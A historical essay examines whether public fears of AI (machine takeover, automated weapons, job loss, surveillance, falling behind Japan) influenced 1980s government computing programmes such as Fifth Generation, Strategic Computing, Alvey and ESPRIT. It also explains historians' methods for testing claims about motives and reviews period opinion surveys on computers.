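# The influence of public fears about AI on government AI programmes and rules in the 1980s

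## The programmes, the fears and the claim to be tested

In the early 1980s Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community (the forerunner of the European Union) each began a large state programme in advanced computing that included artificial intelligence (AI). In the same years critics and some scientists warned of machines that people would not be able to control, and films depicted them. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, states in general terms that AI was controversial for its social, ethical and philosophical implications, and that the controversy affected both the funding and the aims of research. Whether public fear of AI influenced the programmes of the 1980s depends on which fear is meant, and on whether the claim is that it started, shaped or restrained them.

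### The programmes

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the first of these programmes, the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, in 1982. The name referred to a machine that would succeed four generations of hardware, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military, published its plan for Strategic Computing in October 1983. Britain's Alvey Programme was named after John Alvey, who chaired the committee that proposed it. The European Community's programme was ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) is a useful comparison for these four because American companies set it up and paid for it, so public pressure on officials can explain little about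 it.

| Programme | Sponsor | Dates | Budget | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | MITI, with Japanese computer companies | Began 1982 as a ten-year project; work ended in 1994 | Just under ¥57 billion (about $320 million) | New hardware and AI software for the Japanese society of the 1990s |
| Strategic Computing | DARPA | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Machine intelligence technology to increase US national security and economic strength |
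| Alvey Programme | Three British government departments, with industry | Announced April 1983; ended 1990 | £350 million, about £200 million of it public | Information technology that Britain could sell against foreign competition |
| ESPRIT | European Community, with industry | First phase 1984–1988 | 1,500 million ECU, half of it from the Community | Basic technologies for European industry to compete in the 1990s; industrial cooperation; common standards |
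| MCC | 13 US companies | From the early 1980s | Member companies' money | Joint research for the members |

The sponsors mentioned no danger from intelligent machines in these aims, and nearly all of the aims involved commercial or military strength. This is weaker evidence about the sponsors' motives than it looks, because sponsors write their announcements to suit an audience.

Published figures for the programmes differ, mostly because writers count different things. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) puts the Fifth Generation's funding at $500 million, well above the dollar total in the table. The yen nearly doubled against the dollar in the second half of the decade, so any dollar figure for a Japanese project also depends on the year of conversion.

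DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated the programme's cost at about $600 million for the first five years and fixed yearly sums for only three of them: $50 million, $95 million and $150 million. The $1 billion is the total for the whole decade. Roland and Shiman found no accounting of the spending while researching their history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), which DARPA at first commissioned and then stopped funding. Roland later obtained one through a freedom-of-information request, totalling $1,000,417,775.68, all but about $600,000 of it from fiscal 1984 onward, though the figure is less exact than it looks. The historians also heard, without supporting documents, that secret money passed in and out of the budget, but a former DARPA manager reckoned that the two flows roughly cancelled out.

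The British figures are easier to break down. In the statement that launched the programme, which Hansard (1983), Parliament's official record, prints in full, the government accepted an estimate of £350 million over five years. Universities would do £50 million of the research entirely at public expense. Companies would do the other £300 million and pay half, leaving the state to pay £200 million in total. The Alvey committee had wanted the state to pay 90 per cent of some industrial projects, and peers in the debate put its recommended public share at £234 million. Departments were to find the money within their existing allocations, so the programme did not at first add to public spending. By July 1985, according to Hansard (1985), £133 million had been allocated to 192 projects, though the cash followed more slowly. Some accounts date the programme from 1984, when research was under way,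 but the University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), by a member of the team that evaluated Alvey as it ran, dates it from 1983.

ESPRIT has the most confusing numbers. The Council of the European Communities, made up of national ministers, established it on 28 February 1984 on the initiative of the commissioner Étienne Davignon (CVCE, *Council Decision on the ESPRIT Programme (28 February 1984)*, 1984). That week British ministers gave its cost as 1,500 million ECU, the Community's unit of account, in one answer (Hansard, 1984) and as some £850 million, the same sum, in another (Hansard, 1984). Garvey's figure of $1.5 billion looks like the ECU amount mislabelled as dollars, since an ECU bought less than a dollar in 1984. End dates vary because the programme had overlapping phases. CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies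 (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* describes the first, and CORDIS's *European strategic programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT)* describes a second, from 1987 to 1992.

The size of the American Strategic Computing budget can hardly have inspired ESPRIT, the European programme, although Garvey writes that it did. In April 1983, six months before DARPA published its plan, the minister Lord Trefgarne told the House of Lords that British companies were already taking part in ESPRIT. The American budget may still have helped to enlarge the programme.

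This funding built on expert systems, the most useful AI programs around 1982, which apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow field. The National Research Council's examples include DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules, MYCIN, which helped physicians diagnose blood infections, and XCON, which configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Such programs could rival a specialist in their own field, but a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless.

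### What people feared

The word "fear" covers at least five worries in this history, and they do not push governments in the same direction.

Takeover fear is the fear that intelligent machines will escape human control or displace humans as the ones who decide. Scientists raised it well before the 1980s. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Science* in 1960 that a machine may act too fast for its makers to intervene, so they should be sure the purpose they give it is the one they really want. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good added a mechanism. He argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine, able to outdo any human at every intellectual task, would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.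 Good nevertheless wanted people to build such a machine soon, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The fear of automated weapons and accidental war concerns much less intelligent machines: a computer might misread a situation and fire, or commanders might have no time to overrule it. DARPA's plan gave critics something definite to object to. It discussed autonomous land, sea and air vehicles for reconnaissance and attack, and DARPA expected defence against nuclear missiles to rely almost completely on automated systems, because people could not react fast enough. In the same passage, DARPA admitted that the factors bearing on such decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. It also reported that commanders were uneasy about autonomous systems during the transition from peace to hostilities, when the rules of engagement can change quickly.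 People who think machine intelligence is a fantasy can still hold this fear, and if anything have more reason to, because they expect computers to stay stupid.

Job loss was the fear with the longest public record. Garvey reports that a US Labor Department bibliography listed more than 800 publications on automation and related changes from 1956 to 1963, and that President Kennedy called technological unemployment the major domestic challenge of the 1960s. In 1964 a committee of outsiders petitioned President Johnson about the problem, and later that year he appointed a national body on technology and automation. The alarm faded by the end of the decade, when the thinking machines that AI's pioneers had promised failed to appear. In 1983, by contrast, the British government used jobs to defend Alvey, arguing in part that hundreds of thousands of future jobs would depend on information technology.

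Fear of surveillance is the fear that governments and companies will use computers to watch people and to keep and combine records about them. A computer needs only storage and search to do this, not intelligence, so a law passed in response to this fear may have nothing to do with AI. A data protection act is therefore poor evidence that people worried about machines that think.

The fear of falling behind is the fear that a rival country will gain economic or military power by building a technology first. The best-known American to voice it was Edward Feigenbaum, the computer scientist who had done most to promote expert systems. Garvey describes him touring university departments at his own expense to warn of the Japanese project. *The Fifth Generation*, which he published with the writer Pamela McCorduck in 1983, warned that if America did not act it might become "the first great postindustrial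 agrarian society". Lord Trefgarne's statement on Alvey likewise cited the industry's concern about overseas competition.

This last fear needs to be separated from the others, above all from takeover fear, because the two give people reason to want nearly opposite policies. Someone who fears that Japan will build intelligent machines first wants his own government to hurry, while someone who fears the machines themselves has reason to want it to slow down, or at least to attach conditions. Both will say that AI is powerful and urgent, so a historian who collects alarmed quotations without sorting them can make either fear look like the cause of any policy. People could hold both fears at once, and Good's wish for an early but docile machine shows that even someone who fears a takeover need not oppose building one. But in that case there should be evidence of the worry about control, such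 as a condition or a line of research, and not only a demand for speed.

### Takeover as a speculative risk

A speculative risk is a possible harm that has not yet occurred and whose probability no one can estimate from past cases. Calling a risk speculative does not imply that the harm is unlikely or the worry foolish.

Machine takeover fitted the definition in the 1980s on both counts. No machine had ever escaped human control in the relevant sense, and the systems of the day, which followed brittle rules in narrow fields, gave no basis for estimating how often a much abler machine would do so. Forecasts of when such a machine might exist were no better a guide. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Garvey recounts that in 1983 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out that Simon and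 Newell had said a quarter of a century earlier that the ambitions people were now attributing to Japan were nearly within reach. An official who heard a new warning about thinking machines had good reason to remember the earlier promises, though failed forecasts of when a machine would arrive are little evidence of what would happen once it did.

The other fears had more precedent than the fear of takeover, though to differing degrees. Machines had displaced workers before, and automated military systems had failed in the field. DARPA's plan describes a computer-controlled radar in a recent conflict that lost all its targets when four aircraft approached together and then split up. The problem took several days to correct. An accidental nuclear war had never happened, but engineers could study the failures that might lead to one. The fear of falling behind Japan had a precedent in Japan's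 success in cars and consumer electronics, although the forecast that it would dominate through AI was untested and turned out to be wrong. Officials find it easier to act on a harm with precedents because they can cite them to a finance ministry. That is a reason to expect takeover fear to leave fewer traces in government papers than the other fears, and to be careful in interpreting its absence, which could mean that nobody was worried or that nobody thought the worry fit to write down.

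### Three versions of the claim

The claim that public fear influenced AI policy can mean that fear caused a programme to exist, that it changed what a programme contained, or that it limited a programme or produced rules. Each of these meanings needs its own evidence.

The claim that fear explains why a programme existed is the hardest to support. It requires evidence that the decision-makers held the fear before they decided, and reason to think they would have decided otherwise without it. A film released after ministers had approved the budget could not have influenced that approval. If the fear was of a machine takeover, the claim must also explain why it led to funding, since dread of a machine is an odd reason to pay for one. Someone would have had to argue that the state should build the machine to learn how to control it, or to keep it out of worse hands, and such an argument ought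 to survive in drafts or letters.

A change of content should be visible when an early draft is compared with a later one, or when researchers' proposals are compared with what the sponsor paid for. DARPA's cost table for fiscal 1984 assigns $26 million to the technology base, $16 million to infrastructure, $6 million to military applications and $2 million to programme support. Research on keeping machines under human control has no heading of its own, but it could fall under one of these four, so only the lists of projects can settle the point. Public worry can affect the content of research. In 1969, amid concern about the military's hold on academic science, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research of direct use to military functions. AI researchers then had to justify their work in those terms. The National Research Council gives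 the amendment a large place in its account of how AI funding changed. However, the worry behind the amendment was about the Pentagon rather than thinking machines.

Limits and rules are the easiest effects to trace, because they leave evidence such as a statute, a condition on a grant or a cancelled project. But programmes shrink for many reasons. DARPA gave up Strategic Computing's goal of machine intelligence around the end of the decade and moved its effort to high-performance computing. Roland and Shiman give a more ordinary explanation than public alarm, that the parts of the system never connected as the plan required, and the National Research Council adds that contractors struggled to meet their milestones. Funding also grew while the programme was at its height, with federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, rising from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million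 in 1988. Fear could have slowed that growth or barred particular uses, but showing this requires identifying a project that officials refused or a rule that they wrote.

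## How historians and policy analysts test claims about motives

A refused project or a new rule would show that officials changed something, but not why they did. To judge whether fear of an AI takeover was the reason, historians have to infer what the people involved were thinking from what they wrote, said and did.

### Why motives are hard to establish

Several people usually share in a decision, and their reasons may differ. Each of the three departments behind the Alvey Programme could have had its own purpose. Strategic Computing had a single sponsor, yet Roland and Shiman found that even its DARPA veterans disagreed about its goals. Such a programme may have no single motive, so it is more useful to ask whose consent the decision needed and why those people gave it.

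Officials also give different reasons to different audiences. A stated reason is the reason officials give an audience, such as a legislature or the press, for a decision. A working reason is the reason that moved the people who made the decision, as far as private records and testimony reveal it. The two may coincide, but Roland and Shiman learned how far they can differ when they showed some of their evidence to the advisory board of their history project. The participants dismissed one document as "cooked" to meet the expectations of Congress. When the historians asked whether they could take any document from the programme at face value, the participants could not think of one. Roland and Shiman took the warning seriously, but they also noticed that discrediting the documents gave more authority to the participants' own recollections.

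Knowing what happened later can distort people's recollections. A manager whose programme missed its targets may remember the targets as modest, and an official interviewed after AI risk has become a public subject may remember a worry he hardly had in 1983. Roland and Shiman report that most of the principals had their own interpretations of Strategic Computing and shaped their interviews accordingly. Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office when the programme began, expressed a common view when he insisted that the historians concentrate on the technology and discount the people and the politics. Someone who sees the programme that way is unlikely to mention public fear as an influence, even if it was one.

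In *Process Tracing*, the political scientists Bennett and Checkel (2015) recommend a two-step procedure for weighing a speaker's statements. Analysts first estimate what the speaker stood to gain from being believed and discount the statement accordingly. They then use the statement to revise their estimate of the speaker's motives before judging the next statement. People are more convincing when they speak against their own interest, as when the billionaire Warren Buffett argues for higher taxes on the rich. Analysts also weigh private statements differently from public ones, and spontaneous remarks differently from prepared ones.

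A statement is stronger evidence of motive when it works against the speaker's interests. A DARPA director who tells Congress that Japan is pulling ahead provides weak evidence of his motive, because the argument helps his budget. If he told Congress that he feared losing control of the machines he wanted it to fund, the evidence would be much stronger. A promise that humans will stay in charge is also weak evidence, since he may only be trying to quiet critics. Private papers deserve more trust than speeches, but a memo to a superior also has an audience, and the people who control an archive can choose what to release.

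### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by checking the evidence for each step it implies. Analysts begin by writing down the claim and its rivals. Bennett and Checkel advise them to work out in advance what each rival implies, because people who start with a favourite explanation tend to consider the others only when something fails to fit. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) suggests that the next step can be a simple timeline with a careful description of the situation at each date. Analysts then work out what evidence each step of the claim should have left, and look for it.

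The steps matter because one causal claim contains several smaller ones. In *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera considers a theory in which A leads to q, q leads to r, and r leads to B. It contains six testable claims: the three links, the overall claim that A leads to B, and the two claims that skip one link. For takeover fear, the chain could be: the public fears intelligent machines (A), officials learn of that fear and take it seriously (q), they decide to alter a programme because of it (r), and the contents of the programme change (B). Newspaper warnings, however numerous, support only A. The claim can easily fail at q or r, where evidence is hardest to get.

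Even showing that a proposed cause existed takes work. Collier's example is Nina Tannenwald's 1999 study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after the Second World War. Tannenwald argued that public horror at their use grew into a taboo that policymakers came to accept. She first had to show that people had reacted with horror, how widespread the reaction was, and that it amounted to a taboo. She then had to weigh the taboo against other explanations for the restraint.

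Van Evera sorts evidence by how *certain* it is to appear if the claim is true and how *unique* it is, meaning how unlikely anything else is to have produced it. Combining these two properties gives four tests, which Andrew Bennett and David Collier later refined.

A straw-in-the-wind test uses evidence that the claim only weakly predicts and that other explanations fit too. When Roland and Shiman met Stephen Squires, then the head of a DARPA computing office, in November 1992, they noted his passion for Isaac Asimov and *Star Trek*. He told them that the world was in a crisis of the kind that Asimov's *Foundation* novels describe. A manager who loves science fiction is perhaps a little more likely than his colleagues to have thought about machine takeover, so this evidence slightly supports the claim. But the same taste fits an enthusiast for intelligent machines at least as well, and Roland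 and Shiman understood Squires to mean that computer researchers were ushering in a new era of civilisation. Had he shown no interest in science fiction, that would hardly have weakened the claim. Several pieces of evidence like this can together provide stronger support if they point the same way and come from independent sources.

A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true but could also exist if it is false. In Van Evera's example, the accused is innocent if he was outside the state on the day of the murder, but his presence there does not prove him guilty. Bennett and Checkel note that the more suspects were in the state that day, the less each one's presence counts against him. The claim that fear of an AI takeover shaped Strategic Computing fails if the programme's planners had not met that fear before they settled its contents. Evidence that they had would likewise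 support the claim very little, because the idea was familiar from films and novels.

A more demanding hoop test is whether the fear added anything to the programme or kept anything out of it. A complete list of funded and refused projects with no sign of such a change would eliminate the claim that fear of an AI takeover shaped the programme's contents, while an incomplete list would only weaken it. The political scientist James Mahoney observes that a hoop test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test when there is considerable doubt about its result.

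A smoking-gun test uses evidence that is unique but not certain. Here the claim would pass if a historian found a private memo, written before the final plan, in which someone with power over the budget asked for research on human control because he feared that machines would escape it. The memo would be stronger evidence if an earlier draft of the plan lacked that research. Failing the test would weaken the claim only slightly, because busy people seldom write such memos. The political scientist Blatter, in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, lists "confessions" beside smoking guns as typical evidence in this kind of work. An official's admission that he had acted out of fear of a machine takeover would be a confession, and it would be stronger evidence if he had made it in 1985 than forty years later.

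The hard part of a smoking-gun test is finding evidence that other explanations can't easily account for. Van Evera recounts a dispute about a meeting Kaiser Wilhelm II held with his military leaders on 8 December 1912. Followers of the historian Fritz Fischer took the meeting as proof that the German elite was plotting a major war. Their critics replied that the Kaiser often said things he did not mean. A passage in a DARPA paper that required a human operator would be open to a similar objection, because commanders' unease about autonomous systems could explain the requirement without any thought of takeover. To count as a smoking gun, the passage would have to mention takeover explicitly.

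A doubly decisive test uses evidence that is both certain and unique, like a bank camera's recording of the robbers' faces. The nearest equivalent would be full minutes of the one meeting with the power to settle a programme's contents. If someone at that meeting argued from takeover fear and the others changed the plan in response, the claim would be confirmed. If they went through the plan item by item, gave their reasons and never mentioned the fear, the claim would almost certainly be wrong. Such records are rare. Collier suggests that analysts can sometimes reach the same result by combining weaker tests. His example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which Holmes rules out two suspects in a racehorse trainer's death and concludes that the horse killed him, although each clue against the horse is weak on its own.

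Elimination works for Holmes because his explanations exclude each other, but a government programme can have several causes at once. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations are often compatible. Proof that the fear of falling behind drove Strategic Computing would therefore not rule out fear of an AI takeover as another cause. It would remove one reason to believe that takeover fear played a part, since the programme's existence could be explained without it.

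### When silence counts as evidence

Most searches of government papers for fear of an AI takeover will probably find nothing, so it matters a great deal what the absence of evidence proves. Van Evera gives two contrasting examples. No written order from Hitler for the Holocaust survives, yet historians agree that he ordered it. Some historians have also claimed that American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 to seize the Philippines. The leaders' diaries, private letters and official archives don't mention such a plot, which convinces other historians that there was none. Believers in the plot answer that good conspirators leave no records. The disagreement is over how likely a real conspiracy was to leave a trace in the archives.

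An older rule for judging arguments from silence comes from Gilbert Garraghan's *A Guide to Historical Method* (1946), in a passage that the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2024) reprints. Garraghan asked whether the silent witness would certainly have known of the fact, and whether leaving it out would have harmed him, for example in his reputation. An official who had acted on takeover fear would meet the first condition, since he would know his own reason, but not the second. He lost nothing by leaving the fear out of a budget request and might have looked foolish if he had included it. A campaigner's silence is better evidence, because a campaigner who had forced an agency to change its plans would have wanted the credit. *Revisiting the Argument from Silence* reports Lange's view that each such argument needs its own assessment and that none is conclusive.

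Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes judgements about motives explicit. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that an analyst begins with a 20 per cent probability that fear of an AI takeover mattered to a programme. If it did matter, she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of finding no mention of it in the records. If it did not, she puts that chance at 95 per cent, allowing for a stray remark that had no effect. She searches the records and finds no mention, which lowers her probability that the fear mattered from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent.

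There were two ways for this to happen. Fear mattered and left no trace with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. It did not matter, and nobody mentioned it, with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The new probability that fear mattered is the first as a share of both:

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.76) ≈ 0.07

Silence has lowered her estimate from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the agency withheld many of its files, silence would be likely even if fear had mattered, so she would raise that probability from 0.3 to 0.7. The calculation would become 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.76), and her estimate would fall only to about 16 per cent. The table adds two further cases.

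| What the analyst finds | Probability if fear mattered | Probability if it did not | New estimate, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention, good access | 0.30 | 0.95 | 7% |
| No mention, poor access | 0.70 | 0.95 | 16% |
| No mention in two independent collections, good access | 0.09 | 0.90 | 2% |
| A mention, good access | 0.70 | 0.05 | 78% |

For Strategic Computing the poor-access row is the more realistic, since Roland and Shiman never gained complete access to DARPA's records. The third row assumes that the second collection is independent of the first. If it consists of copies from the first, or if the same officials removed papers from both, finding nothing in it adds almost no evidence. The last row shows why historians are right to keep looking after many fruitless searches, because one good document would change the estimate much more than finding nothing does. But the 0.05 assumes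 that irrelevant mentions are rare, and if officials often joked about robots taking over, a joke in the files would prove very little.

Bennett and Checkel argue that contradictory evidence lowers the probability of a claim, while evidence that is not yet available limits how confident anyone should be about it. They recommend predicting what closed files will contain before the files are opened. Checkel did this in a study of how members of small groups in international organisations influence one another. He based his predictions on interviews and documents, and minutes declassified later confirmed them. Anyone who thinks that fear of an AI takeover influenced DARPA could likewise predict now what the unreleased files should contain.

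### Timing, counterfactuals and comparisons

Timing is the easiest hoop test to use, but analysts have to apply it to each decision separately. A warning printed in 1984 came too late to influence DARPA's plan of October 1983, but it could have affected the choice of projects in 1986.

The choice of starting point also affects the answer. Bennett and Checkel suggest starting at a moment when events could have gone another way, and mention that critics faulted Robert Putnam for tracing the politics of modern Italy back to the eleventh century. A history of takeover fear that begins with Norbert Wiener in 1960 has a milder form of this problem. The fear was already more than twenty years old when the programmes started, so it cannot by itself explain why they started between 1982 and 1984. Something must have changed shortly before then, possibly the fear itself.

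Two things that rise together may share a cause. Van Evera's example is that sales of mittens and snow blowers rise and fall together in the northern United States because both depend on winter weather. Progress in computing could have been such a cause in the early 1980s. Expert systems were attracting attention, which could have encouraged film-makers to imagine thinking machines and ministers to fund them, without either group influencing the other. A count of alarming films and new budgets would therefore not show whether the films had any effect.

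In counterfactual reasoning, an analyst asks what would have happened without the supposed cause if as much else as possible had stayed the same. Collier treats this as a way to describe a single event by comparing it with plausible alternatives that did not happen. For Strategic Computing, an analyst can imagine planners who had never heard of machine takeover but who faced the same Japanese project, Soviet rival and computer scientists looking for support. If she cannot name a project, a condition or a sum of money that would have been different, she has no grounds for saying that fear of takeover shaped the programme. If she can name one, she knows what to look for in the drafts. The exercise produces no evidence of its own, and people tend to imagine the alternative that suits their theory.

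Comparing countries requires less speculation. If two countries began similar programmes and only one had a public worried about AI takeover, the worry was not necessary for starting such a programme. MCC, the American companies' joint venture, can be used for the same kind of comparison. But countries and companies differ in many ways at once, and Bennett and Checkel warn that an overlooked difference can undermine any such comparison. They also point out that different causes can lead to the same outcome in different places. In addition, the four programmes of the early 1980s are not independent cases, because the later ones were partly reactions to Japan's.

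Analysts also use comparison cases, in which fear is documented or said to have influenced funding or rules, to learn what traces such influence leaves. Recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, is a case with clear traces. Van Evera asks of any explanation of a single event whether the supposed cause ever has this kind of effect, and the recombinant DNA case helps answer that question. He also asks whether the cause was present in the case at hand, whether the conditions it needs were met, and whether the steps in between occurred at the right time and place. For example, if an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by setting off worldwide fires, sediment of the right age should contain soot all over the world. Similarly, even with proof that public fear changed the rules for biologists, analysts would still need to find the intermediate steps in computing.

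An influence may also have side effects outside the main chain of events, which Collier, following Mahoney, calls auxiliary outcomes. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", the trainer practises on sheep the injury he plans to inflict on the horse, and the sheep's lameness is an auxiliary outcome. An agency that took the idea of an AI takeover seriously might have commissioned a study of how to control AI, or sent someone to a conference on the subject, even if its main programme didn't change. Finding such a study would make the claim of influence more plausible, but it would be only another "straw in the wind", evidence too weak to confirm the claim.

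### Proposals waiting for a problem

These tests assume that a worry comes first and a policy follows. The American political scientist John Kingdon described how the order can be reversed. In his account of agenda-setting (how governments come to take up some subjects and not others), problems, proposals and political events develop largely separately. Advocates keep a favourite proposal ready, sometimes for years, until a problem gets attention, and then present the proposal as its solution.

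On this account, a computer scientist who already wanted money for machine intelligence could have presented it in 1983 as the answer to Japanese competition. Fear of falling behind would then be the stated reason for the programme, but its designer's actual motive would be an older interest in the research. Similarly, an opponent of military computing might use the fear of an AI takeover to strengthen a case he had first made on other grounds. Analysts can check for this by looking for earlier versions of the proposal. If the same plan was circulating with a different justification before the problem became prominent, the problem did not produce the plan.

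The problem may still have been the reason the plan was adopted. Suppose a research director wanted the programme for scientific reasons, but legislators funded it only because they feared Japan. The director's motive would explain much of the programme's content, but the programme would not have existed without the legislators' fear. Kingdon's account therefore gives analysts a reason to find out who held a fear and whether the decision needed that person's support, rather than dismiss the fear as mere salesmanship.

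### The objection that formal tests are too tidy

A historian can object that formal tests force messy records into tidy hypotheses. Officials change their minds, joke, repeat what they heard at lunch and sign papers they have not read. Analysts who sort papers into evidence for and against a hypothesis tend to leave out whatever fits neither group. They may also use categories that the officials did not. An official in 1983 may have felt a general unease about computers without separating lost jobs, surveillance, accidental war and runaway machines, so a later analyst who asks whether he held "takeover fear" may be relying on a distinction he never made.

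Some political scientists have similar doubts. Bennett and Checkel acknowledge that critics may find their criteria hostile to creativity and playfulness. They also describe interpretive researchers who hold that people and their social setting shape each other continuously, so nobody can cleanly separate cause from effect. They reply that one can often still identify moments when a particular person challenged the accepted way of doing things, or when it stopped someone from acting. In response to the complaint about creativity, they say the criteria exist partly because psychologists have found that people favour evidence for what they already believe. They offer the list as a starting point, tell researchers to stay open to explanations that emerge from the material, and accept that good process tracing may end without a firm conclusion.

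Historians also work more closely to these tests than the objection suggests. Roland and Shiman looked for agreement among participants, checked documents and interviews against each other, attended technical meetings to learn which accounts were credible, and circulated their draft for criticism. They knew that agreement sometimes revealed only a shared misconception, and Bennett and Checkel likewise warn about sources that all have the same bias. Their result differed from a formal analyst's. DARPA's veterans seemed to want a consensus view of the programme, but Roland never found one and chose to present several possible interpretations alongside his own conclusions.

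The objection is strongest against the numbers, because nothing in an archive can show that silence has a probability of 0.3 rather than 0.5. Milstead, who applies a Bayesian method to an argument from silence about the foundations of a religion, draws on both the original argument and its critics to estimate the probabilities. This makes the figures easier to dispute, though they are still not measurements. But a historian who writes that "the files would surely have mentioned it" has made the same estimate in words, which readers will find harder to challenge. The difficulty about categories has no such answer. When a document expresses only a general unease about computers, historians should record it as that and not count it as takeover fear.

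## Opinion surveys, newspapers and films

Pollsters before and during the programmes also mostly measured a general unease about computers. They asked people about jobs, privacy and credit records, and seldom about machines that might escape human control. The surveys are therefore a better guide to how people felt about computers than to how many feared a machine takeover. The psychologist Wagman (1983), in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, complained that most writing on how computers affect people was polemic, with little measurement behind it.

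### Tools, thinking machines and lost jobs

Robert S. Lee surveyed Americans in 1963 and published the results in 1970. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an article about a later Australian survey, summarises his findings as two views of computers, as "beneficial tools of mankind" and as "awesome thinking machines". The second view is closer to fear of a takeover, but it is a belief about what computers can do, and people who hold it can admire computers as easily as dread them.

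The fullest figures are Canadian and come from the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), a report for the federal Department of Communications, which wanted to know whether Canadians would accept computer terminals in their homes. In June 1971 interviewers asked 1,030 people across the country whether they agreed with a series of statements. Twenty-eight per cent agreed that computers "will take over our personal lives" (4 per cent strongly), and 60 per cent disagreed. Many more, about 70 per cent, agreed that computers would cause unemployment (22 per cent strongly), and 62 per cent agreed that computers made individuals feel like numbers.

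The answers depended heavily on the wording. While 37 per cent agreed with the statement that computers threaten personal privacy, 53 per cent answered yes when asked whether computers were likely to lead to breaches of confidentiality. The two questions covered much the same worry, so the 16-point gap is a reason not to treat the 28 per cent as exact.

It is also unclear what those 28 per cent feared. A computer could "take over" someone's personal life by running the household or deciding who gets credit, without escaping anyone's control. The Centre's own factor analysis, which grouped answers that tended to go together, points towards this milder meaning. People who agreed that computers would take over personal lives also tended to agree that they would cause unemployment, make people think less and threaten family life. The statement that computers can think like humans belonged to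 a different group, with statements about their accuracy and skill at making decisions. This suggests that people who expected computers to take over their lives were mostly not reacting to a belief that machines can think. The pattern was loose, however, since all seven groups together accounted for only 53 per cent of the variation in the answers.

In a 1971 survey of Canadians, 14 per cent agreed that computers can think as humans do, and 7 per cent thought computers were more intelligent than the average person. Fear of a computer takeover could have been more common than 7 per cent, because people who thought existing computers unintelligent could still worry about future ones. More than half of the same sample agreed that there was almost no limit to what computers could do. In the United States, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's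 effect* (2026) reports that the share who think computers are more intelligent than people has doubled since 2022.

The clearest sign of takeover fear in the Canadian research comes from conversations held before the survey. In November and December 1970, the Centre held two discussion groups in Montreal, one of men and one of women, and interviewed some younger people individually. It recorded an "overall fear of man being taken over by 'robots'" among other worries. The discussions were loosely structured, so people could raise worries that no questionnaire had suggested to them. But the Centre warned that the groups were too small to give more than a rough indication of opinion. It also noted that the work in Montreal took place at the height of a series of political kidnappings by Quebec separatists, which may have made participants more anxious about the future.

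In 1971, the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an umbrella body for computing associations, and *Time* magazine surveyed the US public about computers. In 1975, the magazine *Creative Computing* surveyed 843 people in the United States and Germany (Ahl 1976, *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 1*) and compared the results with those of the earlier survey. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Creative Computing 1976) reports that 92 per cent of the adults agreed that a person cannot escape the influence of computers and only 4 per cent disagreed. This result is less alarming than it looks because, according to the same source, the AFIPS and *Time* percentages had been virtually the same.

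Anyone who had received a computer-printed bill could agree with that statement. The Creative Computing questionnaire also asked whether computers isolate people, influence elections and create as many jobs as they eliminate, but it had no statement about machines taking control. More than a third of respondents thought that computers dehumanise society to some extent, and about a quarter thought that they take more jobs than they create. Ahl nevertheless found most people "remarkably optimistic" about the benefits. A national survey of Americans, quite possibly the AFIPS one, had found similar views a few years earlier. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), a short notice in the engineering magazine *Computer*, gave the survey's result in its title.

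The Australian survey gives some reason to think the mood had darkened by the early 1980s. As in Canada, respondents worried about both jobs and control. They expressed much concern that computers would put people out of work and dehumanise them, and "disquiet" over the control computers could exercise over their lives. Again, it is unclear from the wording whether they meant control by the machines or by whoever owned them.

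### Privacy on the eve of 1984

The pollster Louis Harris carried out the best-timed American survey, *The Road After 1984*, for a telephone company in early September 1983, a month before DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing. He polled 1,256 members of the public and four groups of 100 leaders: members of Congress and their top aides, corporate executives, science editors and school superintendents.

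*Big Brother is here, poll says* (1983), a news agency report in the Michigan Daily, gives the main results of a poll based on the theme of George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents thought that a society like Orwell's, in which the government watches everyone, was at least somewhat close. Eighty-four per cent thought it would be easy to assemble a file on them containing their credit records, phone calls, travel and buying habits. Yet 83 per cent said that science and technology had done more good than harm.

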